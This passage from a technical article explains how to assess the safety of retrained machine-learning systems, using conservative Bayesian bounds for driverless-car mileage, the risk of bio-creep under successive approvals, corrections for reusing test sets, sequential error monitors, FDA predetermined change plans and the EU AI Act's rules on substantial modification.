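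Western aviation regulators avoid the problem by relying on lists of development objectives and not asking for a probability of design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for good development practice and independent checks, including statistical tests, but mostly for systems that are one layer of protection among several and so have easier targets. Neither approach works well for a driverless car, because engineers can't check a neural network against its design as they check ordinary code, and the 275 million miles would count only for the version that drove them.

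### Starting from a belief the assessor can defend

An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine a driving record with other evidence. Before the test, the assessor states how likely each possible failure rate is, then updates those probabilities with the results. Nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate, so the assessor has to fill the gaps with assumptions. When a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on those assumptions.

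*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the few beliefs they can justify. The method then gives the most pessimistic conclusion that follows from any probability distribution that fits those beliefs.

Strigini (2025) illustrates the reasoning with a hypothetical in which 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, and the other 10 percent on one flight in a hundred. A passenger on a new model, with no other information, faces a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is one of the unsafe 10 percent. That chance shrinks quickly as the model flies safely, because a model that has an accident once in a hundred flights has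 less than a 1 percent chance of completing 500 without one.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to driverless cars. The developer aims for a death rate *ε* of 1.09 per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human rate *p*. Before road testing, the assessor believes with probability *θ* that the car meets this target. The assessor also assumes that the rate can't be lower than *p*<sub>min</sub>, one death in a million billion miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. The goal is to show that the car's rate is no higher than *p*.

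The most pessimistic distribution for a clean record has only two points. It puts all of the belief *θ* exactly at *ε*, the worst rate that still meets the target, and all of the doubt, 1 − *θ*, just above *p*. A car just above *p* fails the claim by the smallest possible amount, so it is the unsafe car that a clean record is least able to expose. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

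θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>].

If an assessor's prior belief that the car meets the target is *θ* = 0.9, then 69 million clean miles raise it to 95 percent. A car at the target would have a 99 percent chance of such a record, and a car just above the human rate would have a 47 percent chance, so the formula gives 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047) = 0.95. With *θ* = 0.1, the assessor needs 476 million clean miles to reach the same confidence. With a prior belief of about 50 percent, the assessor needs about as many miles as RAND's 275 million.

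The saving of 206 million miles therefore comes entirely from the assessor's 90 percent belief that the car is a hundred times safer than people. A regulator who doesn't share that belief has no reason to accept the lower mileage. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Simulations and experience with similar systems can add support. No amount of clean driving can justify claiming a rate below *ε*, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

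One death removes the advantage. The most pessimistic distribution then moves the 90 percent belief to *p*<sub>min</sub>, where a death is least likely, so the death becomes strong evidence that the car belongs to the unsafe 10 percent. With one death, the same claim requires about 1.6 billion miles in total, compared with 435 million in the classical calculation. This total is sensitive to the assumed minimum and falls to about 920 million if *p*<sub>min</sub> is one death in a thousand billion miles.

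### A new version that is probably no worse

Now suppose version A has driven *a* miles without a death, and the developer replaces it with a retrained version B. Zhao and colleagues keep the beliefs about A and add one about the update: with probability *φ*, B's death rate is no higher than A's. They ask how many clean miles *b* the new version has to drive before the assessor is 95 percent sure that it is at least as safe as a human driver. (The same mathematics covers one version that moves to a new city.)

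The most pessimistic distribution now has three points:

| Probability | Version A's death rate | Version B's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| φ + θ − 1 | At the target, ε | At the target, ε |
| 1 − θ | Just above the human rate, p | Just above the human rate, p |
| 1 − φ | Nearly zero, p<sub>min</sub> | Just above the human rate, p |

Only the top row satisfies the claim about B. Multiplying each probability by the chance of a clean record gives

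G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)<sup>a + b</sup>

H = (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>a + b</sup>

J = (1 − φ)(1 − p<sub>min</sub>)<sup>a</sup>(1 − p)<sup>b</sup>

and the assessor's confidence is at least G / (G + H + J). If *φ* is no greater than 1 − *θ*, the top row can be empty, and the guaranteed confidence is zero however far the cars drive.

With *θ* = 0.9 and 69 million clean miles for A, B needs no miles of its own if *φ* is 1, because A's miles then count as if B had driven them. It needs about 19 million if *φ* is 0.99. For *φ* = 0.8, Zhao and colleagues give a figure of around 170 million, and solving the formula gives 177 million. Comparing each figure with what B would need if A had never been on the road shows how much the old record is worth:

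| φ | Miles B needs without A's record | Miles B needs with A's 69 million | Share of A's miles that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 million | 0 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 79 million | 19 million | 87% |
| 0.95 | 112 million | 72 million | 57% |
| 0.9 | 144 million | 117 million | 40% |
| 0.8 | 194 million | 177 million | 25% |

A 5 percent doubt about the update costs more than two-fifths of the old record.

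In the last row, version B needs more than twice the 69 million miles that version A needed, even though A started with no record and B starts with A's record and a favourable opinion of the update. This is because the assessor was 90 percent sure that A met the target but has no such belief about B, and can only infer whether B meets it from uncertain beliefs about A and the update. In the worst case, the 10 percent doubt about A and the 20 percent doubt about the update don't overlap, which leaves only 70 percent confidence that B meets the target.

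Zhao and colleagues argue that it may be unwise to discard A's record and assess B from scratch over 69 million miles, and that this fresh assessment would need its own grounds for a 90 percent belief in B. Some of the old grounds may still hold. If, for example, the belief about A rested on a separately verified braking system that the update doesn't change, much of the evidence may also apply to B. The assessor still has to check that the braking system can handle B's mistakes.

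### When the old record is too good

More clean miles for A do not always reduce the number B needs. With *φ* = 0.8, B needs the fewest, about 161 million, when A has driven roughly 360 million. Beyond that point B needs more, and the number reaches about 258 million when A has driven 10 billion clean miles.

This happens because a very long clean record becomes unlikely even for a car that meets the target. At 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, the chance of 10 billion clean miles is only about 34 percent, but it would be almost 100 percent if A were nearly perfect. The record therefore shifts belief towards the bottom row of the three-point table, where A is nearly perfect and B is no better than a human driver, so the old version's success is no evidence for the new one.

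With *φ* = 0.99, the effect appears much later. B needs no miles of its own when A has between about 93 million and 14 billion clean miles. Under these assumptions, this can happen only if *φ* is about 0.96 or higher.

A very good record for A should not lower confidence in B. It does so here because the assessor has assumed so little. *φ* is the probability that B is no worse than A, and it leaves open how much worse B could be if the update went wrong. If the assessor could also show that B's death rate is at most ten times A's, a near-perfect A would raise confidence in B, since B would then have to be very good too. That requires an argument about how much worse retraining can make a system, which is harder to make than an argument that retraining usually helps.

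### What could justify the belief

A paired test can supply a value for *φ*. The lender in the last section found 150 corrections and 120 new errors. If the lender had no opinion beforehand, that result makes it about 97 percent likely that the new version's error rate is no higher than the old one's. This probability covers ordinary errors, but a carmaker needs one for deaths.

Zhao and colleagues suggest accelerated testing in simulators before each release, growing libraries of regression tests, and limits on what training may change. These measures all make the evidence more relevant to the dangerous cases.

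A developer could also use its own history of updates to support a value of *φ*. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a *φ* of 0.99 with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 past updates, none of them worse than the version before. The developer would also need to know whether each update raised the death rate. One version may drive only a few million miles, which is too few to measure a death rate, so the developer would have to use a more common event as a substitute.

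The usual substitute is the *disengagement*, when a human safety driver takes over or the car hands back control. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's published disengagement data and found them useful for forecasting, but they reject such forecasts as evidence of safety. Some takeovers are unnecessary, and some dangerous moments pass unnoticed. Better software may also make safety drivers less alert, which lowers the count because they miss moments when they should take over. A falling trend does not mean that every update is an improvement. If the latest one had made the car much worse, the forecast would not change until the next failure.

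Regulators already informally accept claims that a new system is equivalent to an old one. American rules let some medical devices reach the market if they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that nobody had worked out mathematically what an assessor can conclude from such claims.

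### Replacing software with something thought to be better

Littlewood and colleagues consider software that acts only on demand, such as a program that shuts down a reactor. They calculate an upper limit on the failure probability an assessor should expect, on average, from a replacement.

Suppose the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the pessimistic average for its chance of failure is about 11 percent, because these beliefs allow for a new system that always fails. Ten clean tests bring the average down to 0.5 percent, and 1,000 bring it to 0.104 percent. Further tests barely help, because the average can never fall below 0.1 percent. The assessor has no grounds for believing that the old system fails less often than that, and before testing knew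 about the new one only by comparison with the old.

The limit disappears if the assessor gives some probability to the old system being free of faults. If that probability is 50 percent, 10,000 clean tests lower the average to about 4 in 100,000. That much confidence can be reasonable for a very simple shutdown program, but it is indefensible for a neural network that reads road signs.

A common shortcut is to use beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the starting beliefs about the new one's. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is optimistic, though it looks cautious when the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's failure probability is uncertain, with an average of about one in 1,000. After 10,000 tests of the new system without a failure, the shortcut gives an average of 0.8 in 10,000, while the worst case is 1.4 in 10,000. After 100,000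 such tests, the worst case is about three times the shortcut's figure.

This is because improvement can turn a terrible system into a mediocre one. A system that fails once in 50 demands has no realistic chance of passing 10,000 tests, but a replacement that fails once in 4,200 demands has about a 9 percent chance. The shortcut puts too much weight on terrible systems, which the tests catch, and too little on mediocre ones, which they often miss.

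Which starting belief is cautious also depends on the claim, so an assessor can't use one pessimistic distribution for everything. The distribution that is most pessimistic about the average failure rate is different from the one that is most pessimistic about staying below a limit, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other produces overconfident answers. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, reach the same conclusion for a third kind of claim, the probability that the next *m* demands will all succeed.

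### Releasing a version in stages

If B drives the miles it needs on public roads, other road users share the risk before the evidence exists. Developers therefore usually start with a few cars and add more as the record grows. Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast developers may add cars.

A developer can estimate the chance of getting through a stated period without a mishap much sooner than a death rate. The simplest version of this estimate starts with a degree of belief that the system has no dangerous design faults. If that belief is 92 percent, a mishap-free record of any length supports 95 percent confidence that the system will run without a mishap for a further period five times as long. If the belief is 50 percent, the further period is only a fifth as long as the record. This further period is called the *confidence horizon*.

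The horizon is measured in miles driven, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If the fleet stays the same size, two clean months justify ten more. If the developer adds cars at a constant rate, total mileage grows with the square of time. Measured in time, the factor of five then shrinks to √6 − 1, or about 1.45, so one clean year justifies about another year and a half.

In one example, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, which gives 120 vehicle-months and a horizon of 600 vehicle-months. That horizon would last ten years at the same fleet size, but only ten months if the factory adds ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon at or above about 15 months.

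The weak point for learned systems is the belief in zero faults. Bishop and colleagues accept that this belief is unrealistic for cars on public roads, and use it there only as an approximation for a short early period, when assuming a very small accident rate gives nearly the same predictions as assuming a rate of zero. They also assume that the system stays the same. If the developer treats a retrained version as new, its clean record starts again from nothing, and the guaranteed confidence is just the starting belief of 92 percent. A developer that releases monthly and treats each version as new gets little from this method.

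A staged release limits how many people a bad version can reach, but it does not make the first cars any safer. The developer still needs good evidence that the version is safe before those cars go on the road.

### Records that look better than they are

All these calculations assume that every mile is an independent trial, but real failures tend to cluster. A car may handle thousands of dry miles and then make several mistakes in one snowstorm. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that ignoring this possibility can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

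Their model has a second unknown besides the failure rate, the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every result is the same as the first. A system might then have a one in 10,000 chance of failing every time, and otherwise succeed every time. It would be almost as likely to pass a million tests in a row as to pass one. Tests that are all unusually easy would have a similar effect.

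In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the same researchers calculate how much this doubt limits an assessor's confidence. Suppose an assessor is 70 percent sure that a reactor protection system has no faults, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its test results cluster. By their formula, confidence that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands can't exceed about 93 percent, however many tests it passes without failure. For a driverless car, where the assessor can't claim zero faults, confidence first rises and then falls, because after a long enough run without failures, clustering explains the record better than the car being safe does.

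A record with no failures can be hard to interpret because it doesn't rule out the extreme case in which every result repeats the one before. An isolated failure followed by a return to normal rules out that case, so later successes count for more, although each failure also adds a large amount to the testing required. An assessor can reduce the doubt about a failure-free record by showing that the miles cover many separate drives, cities and seasons.

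Operating records can also omit details that affect the assessment. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should, and some logs record only that a failure happened. The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails, but after one failure it can greatly change how much new evidence is needed. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion decisions without a failure and then fails once. An assessor who ignores the type of failure needs roughly 10 billion more failure-free decisions to regain 95 percent confidence, while one who takes the type into account needs about 10 trillion.

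The gap arises because the assessor can believe the total failure rate is low without knowing how it divides between the two types. A good monitor's few mistakes might nearly all be needless interventions, so a single observed failure to intervene would be strong evidence against the monitor being good. The size of the gap depends on extreme assumptions, including a minimum rate of one in a million billion for each type. Even under milder assumptions, a fleet's logs should record the kind of failure and the software version. Salako and Muhammad warn that their results apply only between significant software updates, so even these calculations can't be done from a record without version numbers.

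### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo has the largest driverless record discussed here. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June of that year and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Even if a single version had driven all those miles without a death, the total would fall slightly short of RAND's 275 million.

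Waymo's figure of 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers is an average over many software releases, most of which are no longer in the cars. Suppose the newest release had driven the last 5 million miles with the same injury crash rate as human drivers. If all the earlier releases had 82 percent fewer injury crashes, the overall figure would fall only to about 80.5 percent. The average is therefore good evidence that Waymo's way of building releases has worked, but much weaker evidence about the safety of any one release.

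Injury crashes are common enough for Waymo to check a release directly. Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles (an invented figure). An average Waymo release would then have about 5.4 in 10 million miles. A release as bad as human drivers would have about 30, which would be obvious. A release twice as bad as Waymo's average would be harder to detect. If Waymo set its alarm at ten or more crashes, it would get a false alarm for about 5 percent of average releases and detect the doubling about 64 percent of the time.

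Deaths are too rare for such a check. A release with the same death rate as human drivers would have about a 90 percent chance of driving 10 million miles without a death. Any claim about deaths in the newest release therefore has to rest on the records of earlier releases and on the evidence that the update did not make the system less safe.

In 2022, Waymo's engineers described simulated collision tests that compare a candidate release with acceptance criteria. A pass supports the belief that this release is good enough, which is the kind of belief *θ* measures. To support *φ*, the engineers would also have to run the outgoing release on the same scenarios and look for collisions that only the new release has. Recalls can affect either belief. A fault that has been in the software for years lowers confidence that any release containing it met the target, and a fault that an update introduced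 also lowers confidence in the next update.

The two-version formula gives a rough idea of how much the assessor's confidence in the new release matters. Suppose, generously, that a single old release drove all 270 million miles without a death, and that the assessor was 90 percent sure beforehand that it was a hundred times safer than human drivers. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the next release is no worse, the new release needs no miles of its own to support the claim that it matches human drivers. At 95 percent, it needs 22 million miles without a death, and at 90 percent, it needs 88 million.

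## Long series of updates and changes approved in advance

A non-inferiority margin limits how much worse a new version may be than the one it replaces, but not the total loss over many updates. Suppose a developer accepts any version whose error rate is at most one percentage point higher than its predecessor's. Ten updates that each add half a point would all satisfy the rule, but together they would raise the error rate by five points. A bigger test set would not prevent this, because each approval is correct under the rule.

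If the developer compares every version with the original instead, the third update fails, because it is 1.5 points worse. The ceiling on a plant's total risk in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 has a similar effect. But a fixed reference goes out of date. If good updates have cut the error rate from 8 percent to 4 percent, a version with an error rate of 9 percent would still pass. The developer can avoid both problems by requiring each new version to come within a point of every version approved so far, but would then have to keep the old versions working and run them on the new test cases.

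### Bio-creep

Drug researchers call this kind of drift *bio-creep*. It happens when a drug slightly worse than the standard treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, and this repeats over a series of trials. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in medical software. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms, which could not change after approval, but it had just proposed letting manufacturers make updates under a procedure agreed in advance.

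The researchers simulated several approval policies for software that decides whether a patient has a disease. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it catches, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was at most five points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measures switching each time. Every version was acceptable compared with the one before, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternately got worse and better for ten rounds at a time. In a third, the manufacturer kept retraining the same kind of model on a growing dataset, so most updates were improvements.

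| Policy | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Accept every update | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

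Comparing each update with the last approved version led to bio-creep in the first simulation. The manufacturer got almost nine updates approved on average, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by about seven points. Comparing each update with the original version prevented this. It did poorly in the second simulation, however, because the original was too easy to match after the early improvements.

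The policy in the last row tests each candidate against every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each candidate's tests use up part of this allowance, which becomes available again when those tests drop out of the window. All the comparisons for one candidate can share the same part of the allowance, because a bad candidate can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail.

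This protection delays good updates. In the third simulation, the final versions under this policy were about as good as those from accepting every update, but average sensitivity over time was almost ten points lower because improvements arrived later.

The policy also needs the ranking of the versions to stay fairly stable. When Feng and colleagues made versions look better at some times and worse at others, the policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such procedures control errors only if the data distribution stays the same. Scheduled retraining often breaks that condition. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

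### Reusing one test set

The policies above test each candidate on newly collected cases. But labelled cases are expensive, so developers often reuse the same test set, which causes a different kind of error.

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples trains 20 candidates, all exactly as good as its current model, and tests them on the same 10,000 loans. Any two of the models disagree on 2.7 percent of the loans. By luck alone, the highest-scoring candidate will appear to beat the current model by about 0.2 points on average. The lender needs a fresh test set to measure that candidate's performance accurately.

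The problem gets worse if the developer uses the results to design the next candidate. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who started with the best possible model, so changes could only make it worse. The developer changed how much weight the model gave to irrelevant variables, and kept going in the same direction whenever a change passed. The only feedback was whether each candidate had passed. With a test set of 100 cases, 50 attempts and an ordinary 10 percent error rate for each test, the procedure approved at least one inferior model 75 percent of the time. By the end, it indicated that AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

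### Splitting the allowed error rate

The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed false-approval rate among the updates. In the lender's non-inferiority test, a version that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. If ten such versions each take an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 22 percent. Testing each version at 0.25 percent keeps that chance at or below 2.5 percent.

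That is enough only if the developer fixes all ten candidates in advance or sees no results until the end. If the developer learns after each test whether the candidate passed, each new candidate can depend on all the earlier results. There is one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates and four possible third ones, which makes 1,023 over ten updates. If the lender tests each at 2.5/1,023 percent, the total stays within the limit whichever path the developer takes. Exact scores would allow far more paths, so limiting the feedback to pass or fail makes the correction much smaller.

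The lender needed about 212,000 loans for an 80 percent chance of approving one equally good version with a margin of 0.1 points. The same calculation for ten updates gives:

| Procedure | Loans needed |
|---|---|
| One test set, candidates fixed in advance | 360,000 |
| One test set, developer learns pass or fail after each update | 650,000 |
| A fresh test set for each update | 3.6 million in total |

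Reusing the test set therefore takes much less data than replacing it, even with the correction for feedback, because the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible candidates.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built this reasoning into a tool. The user writes down a condition, such as "the new version is at least two points more accurate than the old one", along with the number of updates and the reliability required. The tool then calculates how many test cases the user has to supply. To estimate the accuracy of a model to within *ε*, with a probability of error of at most *δ*, the basic formula is

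n = ln(N/δ) / (2ε²),

where *N* is the number of possible candidates. With 32 updates, *N* is 32 if the developer sees no results and 2<sup>32</sup> if the developer sees pass or fail after each one. For an accuracy within one point and a *δ* of 0.0001, the formula gives about 63,000 cases without feedback and 157,000 with it.

Comparing two versions takes more cases, because both accuracies are uncertain. The basic method needs 267,000 without feedback and 642,000 with it. Renggli and colleagues reduce these numbers by first checking how often the versions disagree on unlabelled cases. If they disagree on at most 10 percent, the requirements fall to about 29,000 and 67,000. People then label only the cases on which the versions disagree, which the researchers put at 2,188 per update. That figure leaves out the correction for repeated use, which raises it to about 6,800 for 32 updates with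 feedback.

The tool also has an intermediate setting, in which the developer learns when a candidate passes but must then supply a new test set. Until a candidate passes, the developer has seen only failures, so there is only one possible path and *N* is 32 again. The developer can reuse the old test set as development data. This setting suits conditions that candidates rarely meet, such as a ten-point improvement, because each test set lasts for many attempts.

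Renggli and colleagues tried the tool on eight successive models a team had submitted to a competition for recognising emotions in text. Their basic formula required 44,268 labelled cases, but the tool could check the first two of their three conditions to within two points using the 5,509 available. Under all three conditions it kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth, a choice consistent with the models' accuracy on the test data.

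### Adding noise and recycling the allowance

The *reusable holdout*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, lets developers see scores as well as pass or fail. A program holds the test set and compares the model's score on it with its score on the training data. If the two are close, the program reports the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it reports the test score with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. The noise hides the effect of any single test case, so the developer cannot tailor a model to particular cases.

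Feng and colleagues point out that noise-based methods need very large test sets or a great deal of noise for their mathematical guarantees to hold, which rules them out for much medical software. They keep pass-or-fail feedback and use a method called alpha-recycling, which aims to limit the probability of approving even one unacceptable version while wasting less of the allowed error rate.

Suppose a developer allows a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving at least one of two planned updates, and splits that allowance equally between them. If the first update passes, its 5 percent moves to the second, which is then tested at 10 percent. The overall limit still holds because a correct first approval uses none of the allowance, and if the first approval was wrong, the error has already occurred and a second one does not change the probability of at least one. Feng and colleagues extend this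 to updates that depend on earlier results. They also loosen the thresholds when successive versions are similar, since similar versions tend to pass or fail together.

In one of their methods, the developer describes a hypothetical series of updates in advance, such as retraining on all the data collected so far with fixed settings. The procedure evaluates these hypothetical versions without revealing their scores. The more closely the real updates resemble them, the smaller the correction needs to be.

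In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 attempts, the ordinary split approved two updates on average. Recycling raised this to 4.5, and the method with hypothetical updates reached 5.5. The AUC of the final approved model was 0.80 with that method and 0.75 with the ordinary split. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive-care records, where the models predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, but the differences were smaller. None of these corrections helps if the patients change and the test set no longer resembles them.

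### Monitoring after release

Once a version is in use, the developer can check its error rate as outcomes arrive, but repeated checks cause the same problem as repeated tests before release. An ordinary 5 percent significance test, repeated after each of ten equal batches of data, gives at least one false alarm about 19 percent of the time. With 100 batches, the figure is about 37 percent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size chosen in advance, not at a moment chosen because the data looked alarming.

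*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that stays valid however often people check it. It works like a series of bets that the error rate is above an agreed limit *ε*. The developer also chooses *δ*, the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm.

1. Start with a wealth of *W*<sub>0</sub> = 1.
2. Before each new case, calculate the average *m* and the variance *v* of recent results, counting an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0.
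3. Set the size of the bet, *λ*, to (*m* − *ε*) / (*v* + (*m* − *ε*)²). If this is negative, use zero, and if it is above 1/(2*ε*), use 1/(2*ε*).
4. When the outcome *z* arrives, update the wealth to *W*<sub>t</sub> = *W*<sub>t−1</sub> × (1 + *λ*(*z* − *ε*)).
5. Raise the alarm if the wealth reaches 1/*δ*.

The monitor sets the size of each bet before the outcome is known, so if the true error rate is at or below the limit, each bet loses money or breaks even on average. By Ville's inequality, a monitor that starts with 1 then has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. This bound holds even if the distribution of cases or the version of the model changes, so a lender can run the monitor through a series of updates without restarting it.

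Suppose the limit is 10 percent and the error rate rises to 15 percent. Once the monitor is using the bet its formula gives for that rate, about 0.38, each error raises the wealth by 35 percent and each correct answer lowers it by 4 percent. The wealth then takes about 270 cases to grow from 1 to 20. If the error rate rises only to 12 percent, it takes about 1,450 cases. The delay is usually longer in practice because the monitor first has to estimate from recent cases how much to bet.

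Timans and colleagues tested the monitor on satellite photographs of buildings and land, which changed over the years after the model's training. It had the shortest delays of the methods that guaranteed a limit on false alarms. A plain running average was faster but rejected some settings too early. A running average over the system's lifetime can also mask a bad new version if earlier versions did well, as Waymo's overall crash figure could. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an established rule that raises an alarm when a lower bound on this running average exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance. That rule suits lasting changes but can be slow to detect recent ones.

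Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, gives dated alarms from a trial on American mortgages. The models predicted which borrowers would repay early, which many do when interest rates fall. Each month, the monitor compares the number of early repayments with the number the model predicted, allowing a tolerance of about 10 percent either way. It calculates how much better a deviation beyond the tolerance explains the count than a deviation exactly at its edge does. If this ratio is *L* in month *t*, the monitor's score is

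R<sub>t</sub> = (R<sub>t−1</sub> + 1) × L<sub>t</sub>,

starting from zero, with an alarm at 20. The added 1 starts a new bet every month, so that a long good record does not slow the response to a later change. In return, the monitor gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms, and may raise one as often as every 20 months on average.

Xu started the monitor in January 2016 on two models, one that stayed fixed from 2015 and one that was retrained every January. Both alarms went off in January 2018, after 24 months. The actual delay may have been shorter, because nobody knows exactly when the predictions went outside the tolerance. Retraining made little difference to how long the alarm lasted. The score was above 20 in 69 of the 116 months for the retrained model and in 70 for the fixed one.

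A separate test of whether the models' scores still distinguished borrowers who repaid early from the others raised no alarm for either model over the same period. This suggests that the lender needed to recalibrate the predictions rather than rebuild the models. Xu also used a third test, which looks for any change in how strongly the scores relate to repayment. In an earlier period, this test raised an alarm in January 2005, when the regularly updated model was retrained for the first time under monitoring. A monitor that assumes a constant relationship can raise an alarm over a planned update as if it were a fault, so its owner needs to restart it or record the date of the update.

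All these monitors need outcomes. If a lender learns only after a year whether a borrower has defaulted, that year adds to the detection delay, and the lender may have updated the model several times by then.

### Change plans in American medical device regulation

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness, or that alters its intended use. A *predetermined change plan* lets the manufacturer obtain permission for a list of future changes when it applies to sell the device. The FDA calls it a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

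| Part | What the manufacturer provides |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each specific change it plans to make, and the characteristics and performance the device should have afterwards |
| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain the model, test each new version and release it, with pass criteria fixed in advance |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the planned changes, and how the protocol will control the risks |

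The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and that version is current. The guidance consists of recommendations, but a federal statute gives the agency the power to approve these plans. The agency reviews the plan together with the device and must decide whether every change in it is safe and effective. If it approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

A manufacturer probably needs a new application for any significant change outside the plan, or for a planned change carried out differently from the protocol. For example, a plan that allows retraining on new images from the same kind of scanner would not cover extending the model to a new disease. If retraining fails, or the new version misses a pass criterion, the manufacturer can't release that version under the plan. Selling a device that departs from its plan generally breaks federal law, and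 the FDA can seize the product or go to court. Changes too small to need FDA permission don't count as departures.

American law partly protects against bio-creep. If a manufacturer claims that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one with a change plan, it must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. A series of small losses in performance under one plan therefore can't lower the standard for the next device. But an updated device can become a basis for comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later application, so the reference can still change.

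For updates within a plan, protection against bio-creep depends on the pass criteria in the protocol. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original device, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. These overall targets are fixed, so they can't drift. But for subgroups, the manufacturer had to show only that the new version was non-inferior to the previous one. If it repeated that comparison over many updates, performance for a small group could decline gradually, and the loss might not show in the overall figures.

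Most manufacturers do not yet use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 (17 percent) of the 168 devices with machine learning that the FDA authorised in 2024 had one. More than half of the 28 were in radiology, four were in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the total number of authorised devices with machine learning grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025. These figures do not include how often manufacturers have updated devices under their plans.

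### Substantial modification in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers of high-risk systems must show that the systems meet the Act's requirements before putting them on the market. This check is called a conformity assessment, and a *substantial modification* makes a new one necessary. The Act defines the term as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, a change to it does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

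The European rule resembles the FDA's plans, but the FDA reviews each plan itself. Under the Act as adopted, providers of many high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to approve the list of planned changes before the system goes into use. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

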